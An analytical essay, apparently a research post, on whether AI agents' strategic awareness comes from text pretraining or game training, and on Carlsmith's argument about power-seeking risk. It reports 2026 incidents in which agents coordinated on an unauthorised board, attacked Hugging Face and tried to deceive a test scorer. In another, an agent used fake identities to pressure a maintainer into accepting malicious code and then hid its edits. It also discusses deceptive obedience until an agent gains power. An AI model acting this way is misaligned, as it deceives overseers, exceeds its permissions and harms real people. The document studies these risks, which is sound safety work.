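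METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to examine the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible and wanted a way to pass anyway.

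They organised themselves much as people do. One agent became the coordinator and sent out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. It reasoned, "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts". Others passed parts of their work to further agents, and the group developed conventions for who owned a piece of work and who could veto it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. In Diplomacy, separately trained agents cooperated badly because each population had invented its own conventions. The agents here shared English, and probably a good deal of knowledge about how people run projects, so they could start cooperating within hours.

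Their picture of the people testing them was less accurate. The agents had read the research paper that describes the test, and concluded from it that an automated scorer would read the record of each attempt and reject any that had cheated. They spent much of their later effort trying to deceive this scorer or find out how it worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, and a simpler form of cheating would have succeeded. Sutton's objection to text would lead us to expect this mistake, since the agents could learn from the paper how such tests usually work but not what OpenAI had done.

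Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. On either account, they were interested in Hugging Face because it might hold useful information. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway.

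In a summary with the same title, Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans (Greenblatt, 2026). The incident is therefore stronger evidence about how agents cooperate and anticipate an institution's judgment of their work than about how they manipulate individuals.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident in the same month that did involve individuals. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had access to the open internet. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press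 a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name.

Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. Its plan assumed that one particular person could approve the code, that apparent support from other users might persuade that person, and that someone can escape a damaged reputation by dropping the name attached to it. All three assumptions are reasonable for volunteer software projects. The agent was using strategic knowledge on a person, not another AI. But the maintainer wasn't persuaded, so the episode shows that the agent planned using assumptions about people, not that those assumptions were especially good.

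AISI isn't sure what the agent thought it was doing. The evidence so far is mixed on whether it believed at times that the maintainer was part of a fictional exercise. If it did, it used what it knew about maintainers but failed to recognise that its actions had real effects, and Carlsmith's definition requires that recognition too. The conditions were also unusual. AISI had the developers' misuse filters switched off, hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in several runs gave them a faulty prompt implying that the task had no legitimate solution. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

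### Which training produced the behaviour

The agents in the 2026 tests and incidents had been through both pretraining and a great deal of reinforcement learning. Their conduct is evidence that they used strategic awareness, but it doesn't show which kind of training that awareness came from. Text is the more likely source of their knowledge of what a software maintainer does, because people have written about it at length, but training on software tasks may also include reviewers who approve or reject code. Their persistence in trying for days probably came from training that rewarded success on long tasks, though text also contains many accounts of persistent people.

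The Hugging Face incident shows the difficulty clearly. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has disclosed that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training in May, two months before the attack. If those agents earned more reward as a result, training would have strengthened the habit of looking for other agents and working with them. The cooperation in July could then have come partly from practice, and not only from what the models had read about teams. METR's investigation did not cover the earlier episodes in training.

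METR wants future investigations to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, The Decoder reports. OpenAI hasn't committed to one stage of training as the cause either, since the plan in its technical report on the incident includes changes to both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Even a complete record of what an agent did and thought in July wouldn't show which stage was responsible. Investigators would also need earlier versions of the same model, including one from before its reinforcement learning began, to see which would have looked for the other agents.

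## What pretraining and game play each add when combined

Researchers have compared versions of one model in this way on a much smaller scale. In some experiments, a network plays the same game with and without pretraining on text. In others, a language model takes the same exams before and after it practises games. None of the games contains a working company or government, so the results don't measure strategic awareness directly. They can still help show whether text or practice gave an agent knowledge, a general skill, or only a better starting point for further training.

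### The same chores with and without text

In *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (2022), Li, Puig and colleagues worked with VirtualHome, a simulated home where an agent gets requests such as putting two apples in the fridge. They trained the language model GPT-2 further on 20,000 demonstrations to choose the agent's next action. The hardest test used requests that combined familiar objects in new ways. For example, the agent had practised with plates and with the fridge, but had never been asked to put a plate in the fridge.

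Li and colleagues report a 43.6 per cent improvement over other methods on these tasks. But the other methods used different kinds of network, so pretraining wasn't the only difference. It is fairer to compare versions of the same network.

| Version of the network | Success on familiar tasks | Success on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on text | 87.6% | 58.2% |
| Not pretrained | 90.8% | 47.0% |
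| Pretrained, with those weights frozen | 51.2% | 17.0% |
| Pretrained, with its inputs averaged instead of in sequence | 74.0% | 2.0% |

Pretraining raised success on new combinations by about 11 points and made no difference on familiar tasks. The gain seems to owe little to GPT-2 having read about plates and fridges. The researchers tested this by replacing every word with another chosen at random, so a request to put a fork on the table became "brought wise character trees fine yet". After 20,000 demonstrations, the agent given the substituted words succeeded on 58.8 per cent of new combinations, as often as the agent given English. With only 500 demonstrations, English had a small advantage, 22.2 per cent against 18.6.

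So the meaning of the words helped a little when GPT-2 had little practice, but no longer helped once it had more. Most of the 11 points probably came from a general skill in handling sequences, which GPT-2 had learned from text but could apply to any symbols.

Pretraining didn't solve the problem of rare rewards either. Without demonstrations, ordinary reinforcement learning with the same main network never completed a task. The researchers got an agent started by relabelling its failures. If it was supposed to fill the fridge but only put an apple on the table, that attempt became a demonstration of putting an apple on the table. After repeated rounds of relabelling, the agent completed 46.7 per cent of familiar tasks, and reinforcement learning could then raise the figure to 53.7 per cent.

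### Borrowing goals from a language model

Other experiments use Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. It has 22 achievements, such as eating a plant, collecting iron and making a stone sword. Many depend on earlier ones, so an agent that acts at random rarely reaches the later ones.

Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, let a language model choose the goals but not the actions. Their method, ELLM, works as follows:

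1. A program describes the agent's surroundings in words.
2. Codex, a language model from OpenAI, reads the description and suggests some goals, such as chopping down a tree.
3. The agent acts, and a program describes what happened.
4. The agent earns a reward if this description is close enough in meaning to one of the goals.

To measure closeness, a second language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers. If $E(c)$ is the list for the description and $E(g_i)$ the list for goal $i$, the reward is

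$$r=\max_i\frac{E(c)\cdot E(g_i)}{\|E(c)\|\,\|E(g_i)\|}$$

as long as this is above a set threshold, and otherwise 0. The agent itself learns to play from scratch.

During training, it unlocked about six achievements per game. Agents rewarded for novelty unlocked fewer than three, and an agent given only valid goals and exact rewards unlocked nine. Du and colleagues had made the game easier in some ways, for instance by strengthening the agent's attacks. They had also added many pointless actions, such as eating a zombie, so common sense could help more.

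About 65 per cent of Codex's suggestions were sensible and achievable, while most of the rest ignored the situation or common sense. Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, so ELLM never rewarded the agent for making one. As in the exploration arithmetic, a prior that leaves out a necessary step can stop an agent from making progress.

The researchers also tested ELLM in Housekeep, a simulator in which a robot tidies misplaced objects. The language model identified 86 and 88 per cent of the correct places in two of the rooms, but only 50 and 67 per cent in the other two. The agent did much better in the first two rooms. Four rooms is a small sample, but the result is what we would expect if the agent benefited from the content of the model's knowledge. In VirtualHome, by contrast, the agent did just as well when the words were scrambled.

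### Reading the paper about the game

In *SPRING* (Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023), a language model itself played the game Crafter, without any training on it. GPT-4 first took notes on the academic paper that introduced Crafter. During play, a separate program turned the screen into text. Before each move, GPT-4 answered nine questions, including which tasks were most urgent and whether it met the requirements for each possible action. Its last answer was its move.

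In the table below, the reward is roughly the number of achievements in a game, with small adjustments for gaining or losing health.

| Player | Training steps | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Not applicable | 14.3 |
| GPT-4 with the paper and nine questions | 0 | 12.3 |
| DreamerV3, trained by reinforcement learning | 1 million | 11.7 |
| GPT-4 with the paper but asked only for its move | 0 | 2.4 |
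| Random play | 0 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4 with nine questions but without the paper | 0 | 0.5 |

GPT-4's lead over DreamerV3 in reward is smaller than the variation between runs. It had a much clearer lead on Crafter's other measure, the score, with 27.3 per cent against 14.5. If $s_i$ is the percentage of games in which a player unlocks achievement $i$, the score is

$$S=\exp\left(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\right)-1$$

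The logarithm weights rare achievements heavily. Going from never unlocking an achievement to unlocking it in 1 per cent of games adds $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ to the sum, slightly more than going from 50 to 100 per cent. GPT-4 reached difficult achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe, more than ten times as often as the agents trained by reinforcement learning. Those agents might have kept improving after a million steps, the limit Crafter's designer set.

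This is much better evidence that knowledge helps than the VirtualHome result, because the researchers removed the information without changing the model. GPT-4 did worse than random play without the paper and barely better than random play with the paper but no questions, so the questions mattered almost as much as the paper. This is another example of the knowing-doing gap, and a fixed list of questions closed most of it without further training.

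Wu and colleagues say that Crafter was new to GPT-4 because the game came out after the model's training data ended. But in *Mars* (2024), GPT-4 correctly answered 81 per cent of 72 multiple-choice questions about the game's rules. It may have known most of the rules from Minecraft or from common sense. If so, its reward of 0.5 without the paper would be due more to failing to use what it knew than to not knowing enough, although it's easier to recognise a rule in a quiz than to remember it at the right moment.

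The agent also depended on what the paper included. It never placed a stone, which random players do easily, because the paper didn't describe this as useful. In another test, the researchers deleted from the text the fact that making a wooden pickaxe requires a nearby table. GPT-4 eventually worked this out through several failed attempts, but the delay lowered its reward from 12.3 to 9.4.

Knowledge can also do harm if the world has changed. *Mars* includes versions of Crafter that contradict common sense. In one type, the agent did worse when it was given the usual rules, perhaps because those rules made the strange ones harder to accept.

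Combining pretraining with game play seems to work better than either alone. In *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024), an agent trained by reinforcement learning while GPT-4 gave it hints every ten steps. It beat DreamerV3 and SPRING after one million steps, and its lead over SPRING was significantly larger after five million. SPRING couldn't improve with practice because its weights and notes stayed the same between games.

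### Wikipedia and random numbers

An agent can also do better after pretraining on text that is no use for its task. Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022), in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, studied simulated bodies that learn to run or hop. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from recordings of earlier attempts and cannot make new ones. Their network, a Decision Transformer, treats a recording as a sequence to predict:

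$$(\hat R_1,s_1,a_1,\hat R_2,s_2,a_2,\dots)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the body, $a_t$ is the action, and $\hat R_t$ is the total reward still to come. To use the trained network, a researcher sets $\hat R_1$ to a high value, and the network predicts the actions that would go with a reward that high.

Reid and colleagues could train the network on Wikipedia first because the format is so similar to text. This raised the average score from 74.7 to 78.3, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100. Starting from GPT-2 gave 80.1. Training was also three to six times as fast. A network pretrained to predict the pixels of images scored only 3.7, which suggested that language had some special value. The researchers imagined a future in which everyone would use a pretrained language model for this kind of learning.

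It's hard to see how Wikipedia articles could help a network choose forces for a simulated knee. Researchers at New York University tested whether the text's meaning mattered in *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) by replacing Wikipedia with meaningless sequences. They invented 100 symbols and gave each one random probabilities for which symbol would come next. The network learned to predict these sequences, then trained on the recordings as before. In a simpler version, every symbol was equally likely at every step, so there was no pattern to learn.

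| What the network trained on first | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia | 69.9 |
| Symbols with no pattern | 71.3 |
| Symbols that depend on the one before | 73.6 |

The scores aren't comparable with those of Reid and colleagues, who used fewer tasks and stopped training early. In this table, pretraining on random symbols worked at least as well as pretraining on Wikipedia. The network needed only 1,000 updates on the dependent symbols to match 80,000 updates on Wikipedia.

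The gain from text can be split into two parts, using the symbols with no pattern as the control:

$$\underbrace{69.9-67.7}_{\text{gain from text: }2.2}=\underbrace{(71.3-67.7)}_{\text{gain from any pretraining: }3.6}+\underbrace{(69.9-71.3)}_{\text{extra gain from text: }-1.4}$$

Only the second part could come from what the Wikipedia articles say, and it is negative. Scores on a single task typically varied by about five points between runs, so Wikipedia may not be worse than random symbols, but the experiment gives no reason to think that knowledge from the articles helped. The researchers suspect that early training on almost anything leaves the weights in a state that makes later training go more smoothly. A different algorithm with a different kind of network also improved after training on random data, from 78.0 to as much as 85.6.

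Given this result, showing that a pretrained agent beats one trained from scratch isn't enough to establish that it does better because of what it has read. Researchers also have to change what the agent reads while keeping the rest of the training as similar as possible. The biology filter did this, and removing Crafter's paper from the prompt had the same purpose.

Text could still teach an agent something useful despite the random-symbol control, which tested a network of only three layers on hopping, a task where human writing has little to offer. GPT-4 could not have learned from random symbols that it needed a table to make a pickaxe in Crafter. Knowledge should matter at least as much for an agent that has to get a budget approved, but nobody appears to have run the equivalent control for a large agent doing office work.

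### Self-play for a language model

The opposite experiment adds games to a model already pretrained on a large amount of text. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a poker game with three cards, and a simple negotiation game. One model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. It was rewarded only at the end of each game, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

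The two sides of a game don't always have equal chances, so the researchers kept a running average of the reward, $b_{G,p}$, for each game $G$ and side $p$. They then trained the model on the difference between its actual reward and this average:

$$A_{G,p}=R_p-b_{G,p}$$

Suppose the first player at noughts and crosses averages a score of 0.3 and the second −0.3. A win scores 1, but each player's average is subtracted from it, so it counts as 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second, for whom winning is harder. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped reasoning and wrote only their moves.

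The researchers then gave the models eight tests, mostly in mathematics and science. For comparison, they trained copies of the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Starting model | Average before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
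| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Surprisingly, training on noughts and crosses and small-stakes poker helps with olympiad problems. Liu and colleagues attribute this to habits of reasoning that carry over to mathematics. In poker, a model might work out separately what happens if it folds and if it calls, and the same division into cases helps in algebra. The researchers had GPT-4.1 look for such habits in games and in mathematical solutions. Late in training, division into cases appeared in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78 per cent of the games but only 28 per cent of the solutions.

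The first three models in the table had little or no training as assistants, and they gained 8 to 10.5 points. The last two already had such training and gained only 2.0 and 1.4. This suggests that much of what the games taught could also be learned in other ways. The content of the games seems to have mattered little, since three-card poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, nearly as high as all three games together.

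One of the tests, MMLU-Pro, includes questions on law, business and psychology, and the same model's score rose from 47.2 to 58.5 after game training. Noughts and crosses doesn't teach contract law, so the model was probably making better use of what it had read. Part of the difference may come from the test format, since the researchers gave the model worked examples when they tested it before game training.

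### Negotiation and deception

Of the three games, Negotiation is the most relevant to strategic awareness. Liu and colleagues also tested their models on Truth and Deception, a game the models had not trained on. The percentages below are win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Model | Negotiation game | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Before game training | 15.6% | 49.6% |
| Trained only on negotiation | 39.1% | 82.8% |
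| Trained on all three games | 33.2% | 84.0% |
| Ordinary instruction-tuned model | 46.2% | 75.5% |

Self-play improved both results, including the one at Truth and Deception, a game the models hadn't practised. But the ordinary instruction-tuned model won more often at negotiation than the model trained only on negotiation. It's also unclear how much of the improvement at Truth and Deception comes from understanding opponents, because the model trained only on poker won about as often there (81.6 per cent) as the one trained only on negotiation.

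In self-play, a model's opponent was trained on the same texts and has the same habits, so the games give the model no new evidence about people. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) tested whether skill gained in self-play still works with humans. Two players negotiate over how to divide a set of objects, and the rewards can be changed to make the game cooperative or competitive. After self-play, the models also scored several times higher with human partners than they had before.

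Unlike the Diplomacy agents trained from scratch, these models already shared a language with people. But their higher scores with people don't prove that they understand people better, because a model can also score higher by following the rules more reliably and completing deals.

### Arcade games and photographs

Games can also improve models that work with images. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), a model with 7 billion weights practised simple arcade games such as Snake. On average, it improved more on three tests of mathematics with pictures than a model trained directly on mathematics did. In *Game-RL* (2025), four models trained on questions about games improved by only 1.16 to 3.82 per cent on games they had not seen. Playing Snake teaches a model to keep track of positions, which is useful in geometry, but gives it no practice in negotiation.

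*Game2Real-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the newest comparison of games with real scenes, tested 25 models without training them. Each model was given 1,000 visual puzzles from games and 400 questions about real scenes, such as stages in assembling furniture. Models that did well on one set tended to do well on the other (the correlation was 0.935). But the models ranged from small ones with 2 billion weights to GPT-5.6 Sol, and a more capable model would probably do better at both, so the correlation doesn't show that getting better at games would make a model better at understanding real scenes.

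The researchers also showed four models one solved game puzzle before asking about a real scene, meaning a photograph or video of physical objects. This helped several of them with problems with many constraints, but it made all four worse at noticing fine detail. None of these experiments tested whether game practice teaches a model anything about how real people or institutions behave.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

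Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem in one attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

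$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem 2 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning then raises its success rate on the first to 60 per cent, but the model stops trying the approach that sometimes solved the second.

| | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 30% | 50% |

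Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. They concluded that the training had mostly made the models better at finding solutions the base models could already produce, and sometimes narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

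Two main replies followed. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA trained a model for much longer and on more varied tasks, after which it solved some problems that the base model never solved, even with many attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues objected to the measure, because a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, especially if the answer is a small whole number. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, the trained models kept their advantage.

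*ProRL*'s results make it hard to claim that reinforcement learning can never add an ability. Yue and colleagues may still be right about most of the shorter training runs they studied. SPIRAL's gains fit either view, but they were small in models that had already had further training, which suggests that the games mainly brought out existing skills.

For an agent that acts in the world, making an ability reliable may matter as much as adding a new one. A mathematician can check 256 attempted proofs and keep the one that works, but an agent that wants a manager's approval can't try 256 different requests, because the manager will remember the first. If training raises the chance of choosing the right request from 1 per cent to 60, the agent can achieve more, even if the base model would occasionally have written the same request.

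### Unfamiliar games without instructions

Supporters of game worlds could reply that the skill that matters is learning how an unfamiliar world works, as DeepMind's AdA did from scratch. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this skill in agents built on language models. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, but the best frontier model scored less than 1 per cent when the benchmark came out that March.

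That result describes only the models of that time. An agent's score also depends partly on its harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game and manages the record of earlier moves. When two agents use different harnesses, a gap between their scores may not come from their training.

Even a high score wouldn't show how an agent acquired the skill, because developers of the leading agents use both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the reinforcement learning may include similar puzzles.

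Google DeepMind returned to rich game worlds in November 2025, when it announced SIMA 2, an agent built on its language model Gemini. SIMA 2 plays three-dimensional video games by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. It first learned from recordings of people playing. It can then practise in a new game by itself, with Gemini proposing tasks and estimating how well it did. DeepMind says the agent can apply an idea from one game in another, for example from mining to harvesting, but that it still struggles with very long tasks and remembers only a short stretch of play.

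In XLand, designers had to write the language of goals and the rules for choosing tasks. In SIMA 2, Gemini, a model trained largely on human data, does much of that work, so what people have written helps to determine both what the agent practises and what counts as success. This makes practice easier to set up, but it also means that Gemini's mistakes can end up in the agent's training. ELLM had the same problem on a small scale, with about a third of the rewards going to actions that made no sense, such as trying to drink a tree.

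## What the shift changes in the argument for risk from power-seeking AI

SIMA 2 practises in game worlds, but it doesn't need them to learn what a bank or a government is, because its underlying model, Gemini, has already learned that from human text. When the most capable agents were trained in games, people could argue that no AI system would seek power over humans until somebody built a game world rich enough to teach it about humans. Text pretraining defeats that argument's premise that an AI system needs such a world to learn about humans.

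### The game-world argument and its repair

The argument is a reconstruction from several writers' ideas, and it needs roughly these premises:

1. An AI system poses the risk in Carlsmith's report only if it is strategically aware, which means that it plans with reasonably accurate models of what power over people would bring about.
2. An agent's world model covers only what its training let it learn.
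3. Only a very rich game world would teach an agent about power over people.
4. So agents that pose this risk must wait for such worlds.

On this view, we could judge how dangerous an agent is by looking at the simulator it trained in. XLand had coloured objects but no companies, so an agent trained there could not scheme against a company.

Pretraining shows that the third premise is false. It was plausible only while agents learned everything they knew in games. Agents can now learn about takeovers, dismissals and power cuts from a newspaper archive, without anyone having to simulate them first.

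The idea that training limits an agent's world model still holds in a broader form, in which the limit is what the agent can learn or infer from everything it encounters, both in training and afterwards. The models in the biology filtering experiment could still use a fact missing from their training data when it appeared in the prompt. Carlsmith adds that a sophisticated system might infer strategically important information from a source that seemed harmless to people.

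The argument also still requires strategic awareness, with one exception. An agent might value power for its own sake because having power was correlated with good performance in training. It could then grab resources out of habit, much as the hiders locked away ramps, without modeling the effects of having power over people. People could probably stop such an agent more easily, because it wouldn't foresee what they would do.

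The repaired argument has a different conclusion:

1. An AI system poses the risk in Carlsmith's report only if it is strategically aware.
2. An agent's world model covers what it can learn or infer from its training and from whatever it meets later.
3. Human text describes power over people in great detail.
4. So an agent can have strategic knowledge once it has learned enough from human text, with or without a rich game world.

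This conclusion concerns only knowledge, and leaves open when the agent will plan with it.

The original argument still applies to an agent trained without any human data. If Ineffable Intelligence trained its superlearner in simulations without people, the agent wouldn't know that a board can dismiss a chief executive, however well it reasoned. This ignorance offers protection only until the agent receives information about the human world, and it needs some before anyone can use it. An engineer who wants it to design a bridge has to tell it about traffic, budgets and safety rules.

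Nobody knows how quickly such an agent would catch up. AdA worked out unfamiliar rules in a few attempts, but those rules only concerned coloured shapes. DORA, which learned Diplomacy from scratch, was only about average among human players. A much more capable agent might become strategically aware soon after someone gave it a library, and its developers would then have no record of how it behaves when it understands its situation.

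### Knowledge before reliable planning

An agent trained in a game learns from the same rewards both what a resource is worth and how to get it. A pretrained model, by contrast, may know what a shutdown is long before it can carry out a ten-step plan to avoid one, so it doesn't have to learn about shutdowns when its planning improves. A developer who makes an agent more persistent at repairing software could therefore also make it better at plans that involve people, without teaching it anything new about them.

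This order also lets researchers question and test a knowledgeable model while its plans are still poor and its mistakes are easy to catch. In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith says people can probably get a lot of useful intellectual work from systems that lack some part of dangerous agency, such as coherent behaviour driven by plans.

But developers can't count on the ability to plan emerging last. Carlsmith's earlier report allows that a text predictor could develop internal planning without anyone noticing. The interval before planning emerges may also be short. By July 2026, leading agents were already using what they knew about software maintainers to pressure a real one.

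### Limits on the training environment

Carlsmith lists preventing strategic awareness as one way to control an AI system's capabilities. With a game-trained agent, a developer could do this by leaving banks, servers and the agent's operators out of the game. The same restriction comes too late for a pretrained agent like Gemini, which still has what it learned about governments in pretraining when it plays a mining game.

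Developers can try to limit the training text instead, but strategic knowledge is spread too widely for a filter to remove. Carlsmith also suggests building specialised systems, since one that is good at a single kind of research, but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy, would be much less dangerous and could be just as useful for curing cancer. This approach restricts what the system does well rather than what it knows. It is harder when developers start with a general model that already has some ability in all these areas.

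This leaves goals and oversight. Carlsmith calls shaping what an AI wants *motivation control*, and oversight is part of what he calls *option control*, which shapes what an AI is able to do. He compares them to the way societies prevent crime, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with. He thinks AI safety research has focused too much on extreme versions of each, such as an AI that people could trust with unlimited power.

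The environment still matters a great deal, because it determines which skills an agent practises, and a secure boundary restricts the agent whatever it has read. An agent that understands banks perfectly can't move money without an account or a network connection. But the boundary has to withstand an agent that knows about computers, and OpenAI's test environment failed to do so in July 2026.

### What harmless game agents can tell us

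AlphaGo never tried to stop anyone from turning it off. This might look like reassuring evidence about planning agents, but AlphaGo could not have represented the attempt. Suppose an observer wants to know whether an agent's goals would be bad for people if it understood them. Bayes' rule gives the odds after the observer has seen harmless behaviour:

$$\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{harmless})}{P(\text{good}\mid\text{harmless})}=\frac{P(\text{harmless}\mid\text{bad})}{P(\text{harmless}\mid\text{good})}\times\frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})}$$

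An agent that models only a Go board will not deliberately harm people, whatever its goals are. Both probabilities in the first fraction on the right are therefore 1, so the odds that its goals are bad stay the same even after a million games. If an agent understood people and had opportunities to harm them, and half of all agents with bad goals would have done so by now, its harmless behaviour would halve those odds.

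Early language models give little reassurance for a different reason. GPT-3 was trained on text about shutdown, but it rarely had a chance to act and might not have used that information to plan.

Game agents still provide some evidence about how agents behave inside their games. Carlsmith cites the hide-and-seek agents' control of the ramps as a rudimentary case of an AI discovering that resources are useful. The *Overcooked* agents give some reason for optimism, since varied training made several of them good partners for people. We can't infer from either result what a pretrained agent would do with a company's bank account.

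### Ngo on goals that outlast training

Where a pretrained agent learned about power is a separate question from why it might pursue it. For an agent trained in a game, competition could explain both. Richard Ngo explained why this worried him in a 2020 essay on multi-agent safety. He thought general intelligence might well emerge in large simulated worlds where agents compete and cooperate, since human intelligence had evolved in a similar way.

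Suppose developers reward a group of agents for gathering virtual food. To get more of it, the agents might work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions. Developers would choose this kind of reward because it makes the agents compete, not because anyone cares about the food. Most of the interesting behaviour would come from the agents' effects on one another. Developers could add a penalty for undesirable behaviour, but it isn't clear what counts as undesirable in a world where the tasks have no value of their own.

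The agents would then need only a little further training for real jobs. Ngo compares this with human history. Over a very long time, people evolved memory, abstract thought and an understanding of other minds. A few years of learning are now enough for someone to do a job that evolution never selected for, but people still have the drives they evolved.

Suppose an agent has come to value resources because gathering them reliably helped throughout its long training. Its developers then train it to run a company without hoarding resources for itself. It could lose the old goal, or it could realise that the best way to gather resources in the long run is to appear obedient until it has more power. In either case, it would look like a good chief executive. Ngo thinks the second outcome is more likely because it takes only one more inference, while the first requires removing a goal that training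 has repeatedly reinforced. He especially expects this with motives that helped in almost every situation, such as gathering resources and building coalitions.

This differs from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with many different goals will seek power because it helps achieve them. Ngo's essay is about how an agent gets its goals. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Ackley and Littman that illustrates how such a motive can outlast its usefulness. In their simulation, trees gave agents a place to hide from predators. The agents evolved such a strong attraction to trees that those too old to reproduce would starve rather than leave them.

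As a remedy, Ngo proposed teaching agents obedience during the long first phase. Humans, or characters representing them, would give instructions inside the simulated world, and agents would receive large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. The instructions should often conflict with the agents' existing motives, so that an agent can't earn the reward by following those motives. The instructions need not resemble anything people would want in the real world.

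One reader objected that agents might learn to obey only because it helped them survive and gather resources. Ngo shared the concern but thought early instruction could make a big difference, perhaps like starting a new task 20 per cent of the way through training instead of 99 per cent.

Today's leading agents spend their first phase of training predicting text, which involves no competition for food. Ngo thought in 2020 that GPT-3 came closest to his two-phase picture, but he wasn't sure it was useful to say that it had motivations. His mechanism could still operate during later reinforcement learning, for instance if OpenAI's agents earned reward by using their unauthorised message boards, though those agents already had the concept of a coalition.

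Ngo was more hopeful about motivation in a later interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. He said that breeding gives dogs, in an abstract sense, an incentive to take over the world, but doesn't push their motives in that direction. He expected training to shape an AI's motives in a similarly messy way. He also said that humans evolved to be much better at expanding into new areas, gathering resources and fighting than at mathematical research. AI systems might therefore surpass people at useful research before they surpass them at seeking power. Training on text and software seems more likely to produce that order than training in worlds where agents fight over food.

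### Human norms and human scheming

Pretraining might also give a model some of the norms that people write about. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) thinks this weakens well-known examples of AI systems that pursue a badly specified goal. In one, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligent system that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours to run more trials.

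Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the same goal and to say whether it would do this. It answered that it would not, because its aim would be to save lives without unnecessary harm. He also discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, when there were plenty of keys, collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks a system trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to make such a mistake.

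In a related point, Ngo told Filan that an AI that aims to resemble humans, instead of pushing as hard as it can towards a target, may become very capable without being equally dangerous. This applies best to a model trained only to imitate, and less well to one also rewarded, through reinforcement learning, for reaching targets.

But the same texts also describe people and machines that break these norms. They include conspirators' letters, records of embezzlers' trials and novels about machines that deceive their makers. A model that predicts a conspirator's letters well has to represent what he is hiding and from whom. The experiment by Tice and colleagues suggests that such material affects how models behave, since models made fewer misaligned choices when trained on less text about AI or more text about well-behaved AIs.

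So a model can learn both the norms and the schemes, and developers can influence which it is more likely to act on. Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence of which a model will act on, because a model can state a norm without following it, as Claude Opus 5 did with the norm against price fixing in the vending-machine tests.

### What else power-seeking requires

Strategic awareness is only part of the first of Carlsmith's six premises. The other five are that developers will have strong incentives to build strategically aware systems, that safe ones will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, that some will seek power in harmful ways, that this will permanently disempower humanity, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. In 2021 he put the chance of all this happening by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later he put it above 10 per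 cent.

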